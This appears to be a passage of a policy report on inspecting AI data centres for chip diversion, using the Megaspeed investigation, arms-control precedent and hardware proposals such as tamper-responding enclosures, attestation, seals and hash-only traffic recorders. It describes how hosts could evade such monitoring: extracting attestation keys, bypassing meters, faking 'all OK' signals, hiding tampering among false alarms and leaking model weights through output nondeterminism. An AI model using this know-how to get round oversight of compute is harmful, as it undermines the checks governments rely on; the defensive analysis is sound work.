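The US government says it identified "suspicious activity" in 2024 involving Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips. Megaspeed denies diverting any chips to China. *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026) reports that investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025 and that Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June. US officials checked the company in person in Singapore that month with local law enforcement, according to CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). The Justice Department later took over the investigation and made it a criminal one.

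Megaspeed says it has passed every inspection. It claims that US export officials, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia all found no violations, according to Mint's *What is Megaspeed?*. ABP Live's *Megaspeed And The High-Stakes Battle To Get Nvidia's Advanced Chips Into China* (2026) reports that Nvidia's internal inquiry also found no evidence of diversion. These results count in Megaspeed's favour, but a visit can only account for the chips at one site on one day, and the company rents space in several countries.

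Malaysia's trade ministry is also still working with customs to find out whether Megaspeed's subsidiary there, Speedmatrix, re-exported any of its chips, according to Știrile ProTV's *Malaezia anchetează o filială Megaspeed, client Nvidia, suspectată de deturnarea cipurilor AI*. Companies may import AI chips into Malaysia without a permit, but since July 2025 they have needed one to re-export high-performance American AI chips. The ministry says it has never given Speedmatrix such a permit.

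Early in 2026, Indonesian police searched the premises of another Megaspeed subsidiary at the FBI's request. A senior official told The Straits Times that they found server racks, apparently never unpacked, but no GPUs (*Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary*, 2026). The official also alleged that much of the hardware Megaspeed bought had passed through Indonesia on its way to China, possibly by private jet. This account rests on one unnamed source. Even if it is accurate, the unopened racks suggest that the chips were never installed there, not that somebody removed them after an inspection.

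Shipping records reviewed by Reuters show that the Indonesian subsidiary imported Nvidia hardware, including H100s, between 2024 and 2026, according to the Daily Jagran's *Indonesian Police Raid Megaspeed's Office At US Request, Find Empty Server Racks*. The records do not show where the chips went next. The chips could have been at another site, since the subsidiary also rented space in an industrial estate outside Jakarta.

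In late November, *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (Free Malaysia Today, 2026) carried a Bloomberg report that two Chinese firms had installed Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. Her link to the site does not establish that Megaspeed supplied the chips.

The United States has since put Speedmatrix on a trade blacklist, and its landlord, DayOne Data Centers, has cut ties with it, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026). The blacklisting does not establish that Speedmatrix broke the law. DayOne's decision is understandable given the liability that landlords now face, but evicting a suspected tenant can make an investigation harder, because the tenant has to move its servers and so has an innocent explanation for shipping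 hardware out. Inspectors should count the chips before the landlord ends the lease and track them to their new location.

### Five kinds of obstruction

The conduct in these cases falls into five groups. Denial includes both refusing entry and falsely saying that there is nothing to find.

| Conduct | Example | What exposed it, or could have |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Iraq kept inspectors outside a barracks for three days in 1991 | Watching the exits; aerial photographs |
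| Denial | Iraq said it had no biological weapons programme | Suppliers' sales records; a defector |
| Substitution | Defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly showed auditors dummy servers | Surveillance footage; making a server perform a calculation |
| Relocation | Iraq drove enrichment equipment away from inspectors | Inspectors' photographs; for chips, import and export records |
| Pressure on staff | Chang allegedly arranged a "friendly" auditor | Auditors the host cannot choose; private interviews |

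A host can put pressure on inspectors as well as on its own employees. In September 2023 Iran barred several of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors, as its safeguards agreement formally allowed. The agency said this removed about a third of its core group working on enrichment in Iran. A host that could veto individual AI inspectors could exclude the few engineers able to recognise a faked training record. The law should let the host object to a named person for a stated reason, such as a recent job with a competitor, and require the inspectorate to send an equally skilled replacement without postponing the visit.

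An inspectorate can see delay or refused entry and respond immediately with the court orders and fines described earlier. Substitution is more dangerous because, if it goes undetected, the host gets a clean inspection report to show its suppliers, its lenders and the next inspector. Inspectors should therefore record in the report whether they only read each server's label or also made the server run a calculation, so that readers know how strong the evidence is.

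Hosts also combine these methods. Iraq delayed inspectors to make relocation possible, and a host with dummy servers would have to control which servers inspectors opened.

### Checks that do not need the host

An inspectorate can compare what its inspectors see on site with information the host does not control. US export officials already work this way. Tavenner lists their sources as trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips from industry, companies' own disclosures and the results of overseas checks.

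Satellite images can confirm that a large data centre exists. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes what to look for in images where each pixel covers 50 centimetres or less. Data halls are usually the largest buildings, with substations, rows of backup generators and cooling equipment nearby. A building of similar size surrounded only by trucks and loading bays is more likely to be a warehouse. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, so weekly images of a one-square-kilometre campus could cost as little as $780 a year if the seller had no minimum order.

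In late 2024 the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that the number of chips, their type and their power use are all difficult to determine from images. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that images cannot show the chips, but thinks they can be used to estimate a site's capacity broadly and to check a company's claims about construction. Its method suits sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts. A cluster of 750 H100s, the approximate threshold in the November export rule, needs only about 1 megawatt and could fit inside an ordinary building.

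Power data could have tested the story in the Super Micro case. Assuming an eight-chip server costs about $300,000, $2.5 billion buys about 8,300 servers, or 67,000 chips. Running them would take about 93 MW, nearly the capacity of the 100 MW campus. A buyer using that many servers should have matching electricity bills, either its own or its landlord's, which are harder to forge than a lease because the utility keeps a copy. The buyer could reply that the servers were in storage and so used no power, but chips lose value quickly, so a company that stores thousands of them for months ought to explain why.

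Supplier and customs records allow a simple calculation:

*chips that should be on site = chips delivered − chips lawfully sent elsewhere − chips certified as scrapped*

Suppose suppliers delivered 10,000 chips to a Malaysian host, the government issued no export permits, the host had no other site and inspectors certified 150 chips as scrapped. The site should then hold 9,850 chips. If inspectors count 9,100, the host has to explain the other 750. UNSCOM used much the same method with the growth medium.

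Company accounts allow a rougher version of the same test. According to filings described in Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026), Megaspeed's assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, and its revenue rose from zero to $294 million. Rapid growth is common in AI and does not prove diversion. But a company with billions of dollars in assets should be able to say where they are, and an inspectorate could use the accounts to decide which companies to visit first.

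These sources help most when they are independent. If each of three checks has a 50% chance of exposing a diversion, the chance that at least one does is 87.5%. If all three depend on the same shipping list, one forged document can defeat them all, and the chance stays close to 50%. Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Taiwan indicted nine people, including a senior manager at Nvidia and two Super Micro employees, for allegedly forging documents to hide exports of AI servers to China. Inspectors should therefore collect the same figures from the chipmaker, the server maker, the shipping company and customs, and investigate any differences.

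People who know about a deception can expose it without any equipment. A host that uses thousands of dummy servers needs people to build, deliver and unpack them, so somebody outside the core group may notice. Baker and colleagues propose narrow, confidential channels for staff to report violations, and separate interviews, where inconsistent answers might reveal one. They also consider how to protect whistleblowers from their own government, which may be the violator. But informants can be wrong or dishonest. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US officials relied on an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball, who said the country had mobile biological weapons laboratories and later admitted he had made it up. A tip should be enough to justify an inspection but not a sanction, which needs evidence that inspectors have checked.

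### Why an honest host might refuse

Hosts have legitimate reasons for keeping inspectors out. They have to protect their customers' data and models, and every additional person with access is a security risk. ABP Live reports that Megaspeed managed data-centre access for Chinese companies such as Alibaba, and that the United States tolerated this kind of rental at the time, although it banned the sale of the same chips to China. A host in that position could also want to keep its customer list from American officials, even if all its customers were lawful.

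The fear of espionage has a factual basis. In March 1999 Barton Gellman of The Washington Post reported that American intelligence services had used UNSCOM as cover for three years to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military, without telling the organisation's leaders. According to his account, which relied on US government employees and documents describing the operation, they hid listening equipment in the system that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's monitoring cameras. The eavesdropping served Washington's own purposes and was unrelated to UNSCOM's task, unlike the help UNSCOM had separately accepted from intelligence services to find out how Iraq was hiding weapons.

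The reports damaged UNSCOM's credibility just as it was trying to get back into Iraq, and they gave Iraq a justification for what it had been doing anyway. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new body whose inspectors were UN employees. Many of UNSCOM's inspectors had been on loan from governments that still paid them. Hans Blix, who led the new body, accepted intelligence from governments but insisted that he would not give them information in return.

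Iran has made similar accusations with less support. After an attack in June 2021 on a centrifuge workshop at Karaj, where IAEA cameras were operating, Iranian officials suggested that the attackers might have used the cameras. The agency rejected this. Iranian officials also accused the agency of helping Israel before the strikes of June 2025, which the agency denied. The inspectors had no easy way to disprove the accusations, whether or not Iran believed them.

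AI data centres would give an intelligence service even more reason to misuse inspections. A camera in an Iraqi factory recorded machinery, but a network tap in a data centre could record parts of a model worth billions of dollars. Inspectors from a state that exports chips are the hardest to trust, because their government may want to know what foreign companies are computing as well as where the chips are. Some of Blix's rules would help. The inspectorate should employ its own staff and accept tips without giving information in return. Passing on what inspectors learn for any purpose other than the inspection should be a crime. The inspectorate should also let the host's engineers examine a random sample of each device before any of the devices go into the data hall.

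These precautions also make a refusal easier to interpret. Suppose the tenant at the campus refuses to let inspectors into a hall, citing its customers' secrets. The inspectorate can offer managed access and send inspectors from a neutral country. A tenant worried about secrets would have good reason to accept, or to propose another way to count the chips in the hall. If it rejects every way of counting them, confidentiality is probably not its main concern.

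## Protecting hardware left with a hostile host

Suppose the tenant at the 100 MW campus stops arguing and lets inspectors install their equipment. If the inspectors return every quarter, the tenant has about 90 days alone with each device between visits. It can buy a similar device to practise on, bring in specialists and try again if its first attempt at tampering fails. It also controls the electricity, cooling and cables that the device depends on.

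With that much control, a host may not need to open the device. For example, it could route some of a hall's electricity around a meter, which would then accurately measure only the rest. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, warn that a device added after manufacture is easier to separate from the chip it monitors than one built in. They also think an attacker could more easily feed false readings to a device that sits beside the main flow of data than to one that all the data has to pass through.

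The protection a device needs depends on who might attack it. Ansari expects a company avoiding fees or reports to look mainly for software weaknesses. A well-funded criminal group could buy equipment to extract a secret key from a device's power use or electromagnetic emissions. A state could open up a chip and edit its circuits, but doing this to thousands of chips would be economically implausible. Ansari is more worried that a state would tamper with the design or the factory, so that every device arrived compromised.

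### What tamper protection can do

A tamper-resistant device is hard to open or alter, for example because it has a strong case. This delays a host that tries to break in, but 90 days gives the host plenty of time. A tamper-evident device shows traces of tampering that inspectors can find later, so it deters a host that expects a visit and fears the penalty. A tamper-responding device detects an intrusion and reacts at once, usually by erasing its secrets or disabling the chip it protects.

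Petrie and Aarne think tamper evidence is enough for checking what a host has already done, as long as the host could not tamper with many devices unnoticed. Tamper evidence cannot guarantee what the host will do next. A host willing to break the rules openly would not be deterred by a broken seal, so it could remove a bandwidth limit and start a forbidden training run the same day. Only a device that disabled the chips before the run could start would prevent this.

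One way to detect an intrusion is to embed a fine conductive mesh in the walls of the enclosure. Drilling through the mesh changes its electrical properties, which sensors measure continuously. The device could then erase the private key that the chip uses to sign its statements, and could also blow microscopic fuses that make the chip permanently useless, as *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes. Petrie and Aarne also describe a charged capacitor that would overload the chip's circuits. Engineers could add the capacitor to existing designs, whereas the fuses have to be part of the chip from the start.

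The sensors need a battery, because otherwise the host could switch off the power before opening the case. Immler, Obermaier and colleagues, who design protective covers for circuit boards, say the disadvantages of battery-backed monitoring often discourage people from adopting it. In a data centre, one disadvantage is that workers would have to replace thousands of batteries without triggering the alarm.

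| Design | What it does to an attacker | What the inspectorate has to do | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamper-resistant | Makes the attack slower and more expensive | Visit before the attacker is likely to succeed | None, as there is no alarm |
| Tamper-evident | Leaves a trace | Visit, and compare the device with earlier records | An investigation |
| Tamper-responding | Erases keys or disables the chip | Replace devices that have reacted | Downtime, or a destroyed chip |

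Companies already sell tamper-responding enclosures for the small computers that banks and others use to protect cryptographic keys. When Petrie and Aarne wrote their report in April 2025, four such products had the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US government security standard. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, though researchers had broken an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne still think states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, and say the cost per device is hard to estimate.

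That unknown cost affects whether secretly selling the chips would be profitable. Suppose the tenant wants to sell 712 chips, worth about $21 million at an assumed $30,000 each, and has to defeat one enclosure per chip. If each enclosure cost $1,000 to defeat, the tenant would spend $712,000 and make a large profit. At $100,000 each, it would spend $71 million and lose money. An enclosure can therefore be worth installing even if a state could break it, provided the host needs to break many.

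Ansari argues for tamper evidence like that used in nuclear inspections rather than perfect protection. Cheating should cost companies and criminals more than complying, and an attack by a state should leave evidence that inspectors can find.

### Attestation and the key inside the chip

Attestation lets an inspectorate check remotely what software a chip is running. The manufacturer fuses a unique private key into each chip and records the matching public key. The inspectorate sends the chip a random number. The chip calculates a short code from the software it is running, then uses its private key to sign the code and the random number together. The inspectorate verifies the signature with the public key. Because the random number is new each time, the host cannot reuse an old reply.

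A valid signature shows only that the device that replied has the key. If the host copies the key out of the chip, an ordinary computer can sign false statements about which software the chip is running. Scher and Thiergart say protecting this key is the main security issue for remote location checks. Harack and colleagues say serious questions remain about the security of the keys in new Nvidia GPUs.

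In October 2025, researchers published an attack called TEE.fail that defeated the latest confidential-computing protections from Nvidia, AMD and Intel. The attack needs physical access to the machine and control of its operating system, and a host normally has both. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* describes it as cheap and simple, and says it takes three minutes. The researchers say their equipment cost under $1,000. Two attacks published the month before worked only on machines with an older type of memory.

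All three manufacturers exclude physical attacks from the threats they claim to protect against. This is reasonable for the original market, cloud computing, where customers mainly worry about other customers and remote intruders. But under AI monitoring, the potential attacker is the data centre's owner, who has physical access to the hardware.

In May, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) called for chips that protect an AI model even when the hardware is physically attacked. In July, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) said that confidential computing was not built to withstand sustained attacks by highly capable adversaries. It proposed a secure weight module, a tamper-resistant device that would store an AI model and do all its computing inside one sealed boundary. Newer chips may have better protection than those the researchers attacked, so an inspectorate should check what the manufacturer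 promises for each chip model.

AI companies want this kind of protection themselves because it would make their models harder to steal from a rented data centre, so chipmakers may develop some of it without any law on monitoring. An inspectorate's needs are not identical, though, because it wants to keep the key from the AI company itself.

Attestation can still be useful if something else protects the inside of the server. The tenant would have to open a server to attack it physically, and a seal on the lid could expose that, which attestation cannot do. Attestation is needed as well, because the seal cannot show which software is running.

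### Enclosures and seals

An enclosure can also produce the key itself. A physically unclonable function derives a secret key from tiny, random variations in hardware, such as in the electrical properties of the mesh in an enclosure wall. Cutting the mesh changes these properties, so the device can no longer produce the key or sign its replies. The design needs no battery, because the damage remains even if the power is off. But producing the key can take seconds, which may be too slow to stop some attacks, and a skilled attacker might read the key while the device is using it. Petrie and Aarne suggest combining this design with sensors that react within milliseconds.

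A much simpler fingerprint uses glitter. An inspector covers a screw or joint with glitter glue and photographs it. The flakes settle in a random pattern that would be very hard to reproduce, so a later photograph should reveal whether somebody has replaced the seal. Harack and colleagues mention glitter as a way to identify chips where occasional physical inspections are enough.

Some chips give off up to 1,200 watts of heat, and Petrie and Aarne suggest ways to let it out without leaving an opening for an attacker. Air could pass through metal foam, which leaves no straight path for a tool. For liquid cooling, a closed loop inside the enclosure could transfer heat to a separate loop outside.

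At the campus's assumed repair rate, an enclosure around one server has a 34% chance of needing to be opened within four years. For an enclosure around a rack of eight servers, the chance is 97%. The host could leave broken servers inside and install spares in advance, but this works less well in some network layouts, such as the grid that Google uses for its AI chips, where one failed chip can disrupt the routes between the rest. Large enclosures are quicker to design, but one successful break-in gives the host access to everything inside.

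Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors routinely check a random sample of enclosures. If a host had opened 1% of 10,000 enclosures, 300 checks would probably expose it. But if the host needs to alter only one particular device, such as the recorder on the site's internet connection, the chance that the sample includes it is 3%. Harack and colleagues consider sampling inadequate where a single altered component could compromise the whole system. The inspectorate should therefore examine the few most important devices at every visit and use random samples for the rest.

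### Cameras, laboratory checks and regular signals

Cameras can monitor the hardware between visits. Data centres usually have cameras already, but the host controls them and could edit the recordings. The inspectorate needs its own cameras, each signing its footage with its own key, and somebody has to respond when one stops working. The host can also remove the inspectorate's cameras, as Iran did. Harack and colleagues suggest adding overlapping sensors, such as infrared cameras, microphones, radar and accelerometers, so that a host would have to fool several at once.

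The claim that this kind of monitoring, done correctly, has no effect on the host's security seems optimistic. A microphone can record conversations, and American intelligence officers once hid listening equipment in the system that carried pictures from UN cameras in Iraq. A sensor that reports only whether somebody has touched an enclosure would be easier for a host to accept.

To look for alterations that are invisible from outside, the inspectorate can remove a random sample of devices and take them apart in a laboratory. If the host has altered 5% of the devices, examining 60 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one altered device, assuming the laboratory recognises every alteration. The host should not know in advance which devices inspectors will take, and the inspectorate needs replacements ready so that removing a device does not leave a gap.

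A removed device may hold some of the host's data. Erasing its memory first would protect the host but might destroy evidence of altered software. The two sides could instead record a hash of the software, erase the memory together and then send the hardware away. This would not catch malicious software that also falsified its own hash, so it would be better if the device never stored sensitive data.

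Inspectors could use regular signals from devices to decide which ones to examine sooner. Petrie and Aarne propose that each AI chip frequently send an "all OK" message, so that somebody can investigate if one does not arrive. As in attestation, the chip should sign each message and include a new random number. A host that has copied the signing key could therefore fake these messages too.

Ordinary breakdowns would also interrupt the signals. Meta's records from training Llama 3 suggest about one unexpected hardware failure for every 50,000 GPU-hours, according to Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. At that rate, the campus's 71,000 chips would have about 34 failures a day. That is far more than the 17 hands-on repairs a week assumed earlier, perhaps partly because a restart fixes many failures.

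An inspectorate could not visit 34 times a day. It could wait 24 hours for a device's signal to return and send somebody only if the signal stayed off, or if several devices in the same hall went silent together. But this would give a hostile host 24 hours in which silence had no consequences. A battery-powered tamper sensor that kept recording during the silence would make the delay much less useful to the host.

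### Fifty unexplained alarms a year

Seals can also fail when nobody has touched them, because of heat, vibration or poor glue. Suppose the campus has 10,000 seals, with one on each of its 8,900 servers and the rest on doors, meters and cabinets. If 0.5% of them develop a fault each year (an illustrative assumption), the inspectorate will have 50 unexplained alarms a year, or about one a week. Technicians would break about 890 more during repairs, but each of those should have a work order to explain it.

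If two inspectors spent a day on each alarm, the 50 alarms would take 100 working days a year, which is manageable for a site this large. The bigger problem is that the host can hide real tampering among the false alarms. If faults happen independently, the yearly number of false alarms will usually fall between about 36 and 64. Opening five servers would raise the total from 50 to 55, which would look normal. Opening 20 would raise it to 70, which faults alone would reach in less than 1% of years.

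The total is therefore a poor guide to whether a small amount of tampering has occurred, and one broken seal is poor grounds for a fine. Inspectors should check whether the alarms have something in common. Five broken seals spread across the campus are probably faults, but inspectors should search properly if all five are on neighbouring servers that also stopped sending signals on the same night.

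A second, different seal on each item would help far more than extra inspectors. If each kind fails 0.5% of the time and the faults are independent, both will fail on the same item in the same year once every four years on average. The faults would not be entirely independent, because a technician who drops a tool could break both seals. A glitter seal on the outside and an electronic sensor inside would be less likely to break together.

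False alarms cost much more when the device responds automatically. At the same fault rate, a system that destroyed the chips would wreck about 44 of the 8,900 servers each year, or about 356 chips worth $10.7 million at $30,000 each. *Towards autonomous physical security defenses using machine learning* notes that existing anti-tamper designs react in a fixed way, which can make a system less available to its users. Automatic destruction would be hard to justify at an ordinary commercial site. Erasing the attestation key and summoning an inspector would cost much less, and would still prevent an attacker from using the key if the device reacted in time.

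### What the host fears

The host may find the inspectorate's device just as threatening. Under managed access, the host can hide a screen during a two-day visit, but a monitoring device stays for years. It could contain a hidden radio, copy parts of a model or stop the host's machines.

Harack and colleagues warn that readings of a GPU's power use taken 1,000 times a second can leak data from it, even when the GPU uses confidential computing. Totals for a large group of chips do not create the same danger. The inspectorate should therefore use a power meter that can report only averages, rather than promise to ignore detailed readings.

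If a sensor at a secret military site recorded exactly when a loud sound or electromagnetic pulse arrived, a foreign government could use that time to help work out where the sensor was. This is much less of a concern for a commercial campus that anyone can see from the road.

Devices that can stop a chip raise the strongest objections. Ansari describes one proposal that would cut a chip to 1% of its normal performance if its digital licence expired. If the licensing server failed and every licence on the campus expired, the host would lose about $3.4 million a day. A foreign government could also withhold the licences during an unrelated dispute. Ansari thinks many states would refuse to give another state that power.

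Sharing control of the device would reduce this risk. Petrie and Aarne would allow a change to its rules only if enough of a named group of parties approved it. For example, the device could require signatures from three of five governments before it stopped any chips. This would prevent one government from shutting down a rival's data centre by itself, though it could also let the host's allies block a justified shutdown. Long licences and a grace period after they expire would protect the host from technical failures.

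### A device that neither side has to trust

Baker and colleagues suggest that the host physically limit what the device can send, so that the host does not have to trust the inspectorate's software. Cankaya and colleagues have developed this idea into a design for recording everything that enters or leaves a data centre without relying on a processor that both sides trust.

The device sits on every cable between the AI chips and the outside world. It calculates a hash of each batch of data and sends only the hashes to the inspectorate, through a dedicated optical fibre. A splitter on that fibre gives the host a copy of the signal, so the host can check that it contains only hashes. The host stores the original data. If the inspectorate later asks about a hash, the host sends the matching data to a separate secure facility, which checks it without showing it to the inspectors. Checking 3,200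 randomly chosen records would give a 96% chance of catching a host that had misreported 0.1% of all its records.

The timing of messages and unused space in their headers can also carry hidden information. The device therefore releases data on a fixed schedule and overwrites the unpredictable parts of the headers with random values. Neither side can choose these values alone, because each commits to a secret number before seeing the other's and the device combines the two.

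A hostile host could still hide data in an AI model's answers. Chips do not always produce exactly the same answer when they repeat a calculation, so inspectors have to accept small differences, which the host could use to encode data. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this could leak about 0.1 bits per token, the short piece of text a model produces at each step. At their assumed 2,000 tokens per second for each chip, the campus could leak about 14 million bits a second in the worst case, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in about six and a half days. Making the calculations exactly repeatable would prevent most of this leakage, and some developers have made progress on that.

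The design also assumes that data can leave only through the monitored cables. The host could instead send data out by hidden radio, through signals on the power line, or on a storage device carried by an employee. Baker and colleagues consider surrounding the equipment with a metal cage that blocks radio waves, and checking people as they leave. Enclosing one server would be fairly easy, but enclosing a 100 MW campus would be a major construction project.

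### Joint design and open specifications

Both sides also need to know that the device they installed matches its design. Harack and colleagues suggest that engineers from rival states could build verification equipment together, as American and Soviet teams did for nuclear inspections. The states could instead publish the whole design and pay outsiders to find flaws. Publication would let more people examine the design, including some from countries that trust neither side, while a joint team could better protect any parts that had to stay secret.

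An open design does not prove that a factory followed it. Advanced chips contain tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and nobody knows how to inspect them all without destroying the chip. Harack and colleagues add that there is no known way to prove that two such chips are identical, so taking one apart reveals little for certain about another. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ways to check chips during design and production, found that no single technique gives enough protection, and recommended using several together.

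Using simpler, old-fashioned chips would make the monitoring device easier to check. Laboratories can reliably image single-layer chips with much larger components, whereas the AI chips next to the device are far too complex to inspect. The simpler chips would be slower, which would hardly matter for a power meter but could be a serious problem for a device that has to process all of a server's traffic. Harack and colleagues also raise the possibility of installing two or more recorders designed independently by different parties. If their hashes differed, at least one must have failed or been rigged.

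### One device to install and one to take apart

Arms-control researchers faced the same difficulty with instruments for measuring nuclear warheads. The country that owns the warhead fears that the instrument will be used to steal its design, while the inspectors fear that it has been rigged to identify any object as a warhead. One solution is to build several identical instruments and choose one at random for use. Each side also picks others at random to dismantle in its own laboratory. The supplier cannot know in advance which instrument will be used, so tampering with any of them risks discovery.

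At the campus, the two sides could follow the same procedure:

1. A manufacturer makes more devices than the campus needs, all to the same published design.
2. The host and the inspectorate each commit to a secret number, then reveal them. The combined number determines which devices go to each side's laboratory and which go into the data halls.
3. Both sides seal the devices chosen for installation and keep them under joint guard until technicians fit them.
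4. Each laboratory dismantles its sample and compares the parts with the design. Installation goes ahead only if both are satisfied.

Each of the two laboratories should test its own full sample, because each side may trust only its own results. If someone has altered 1% of the devices, splitting a sample of 300 between the laboratories would cut each one's chance of finding an altered device from 95% to 78%. With 300 for each laboratory, the manufacturer would need to make 10,600 devices to install 10,000. At an assumed $500 each, the 600 extra devices would cost $300,000, excluding laboratory work.

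This procedure protects the inspectorate better than the host. A host that wants to hide a large amount of computing probably has to corrupt many devices, and 300 random examinations would probably catch that. But a spy might need only one corrupted device to steal a model, and the host's laboratory would have less than a 3% chance of picking it. Random selection therefore can't replace physical limits on what each device can send.

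It also does not protect a device after installation. The host could replace a genuine device with a copy a month later, so the inspectorate still needs seals, cameras and return visits. Both sides also need laboratories that can recognise an alteration. This would be easy for the United States or China. A small country would find it harder, but could ask a neutral laboratory to examine its sample.

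### Untested at the scale of a data centre

Nobody appears to have used this whole arrangement at a working AI data centre. Cankaya and colleagues say their design still needs practical testing, and they expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. However, their software simulation handled only 39 million bits a second, while a typical connection at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion. Other companies' equipment already processes traffic at that speed, so the gap may be an engineering problem rather than a fundamental one.

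Protection against the strongest attackers is less certain. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a report on a workshop of hardware, AI and policy researchers, lists protection from state-level attackers and protection of the chip owner's secrets among the open problems. The Hardware AI Governance Lab, an Oxford research group, expected to publish its first hardware design profile in late 2026 and still described proof-of-concept systems as a long-term aim.

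Petrie and Aarne's estimates imply that new AI chips with the protection built in would displace older ones in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer began work. Equipment added to existing chips could arrive sooner.

A pilot in one hall could provide some of the missing figures, such as how often enclosures overheat, how many seals fail and how long repairs take. It should include a team of paid attackers with months of unsupervised access, because a test without them would measure only reliability. The pilot would also have to be fairly large, because a hall with 500 seals and a 0.5% annual fault rate would have only two or three false alarms a year, too few to tell whether a full campus should expect 20 or 100.
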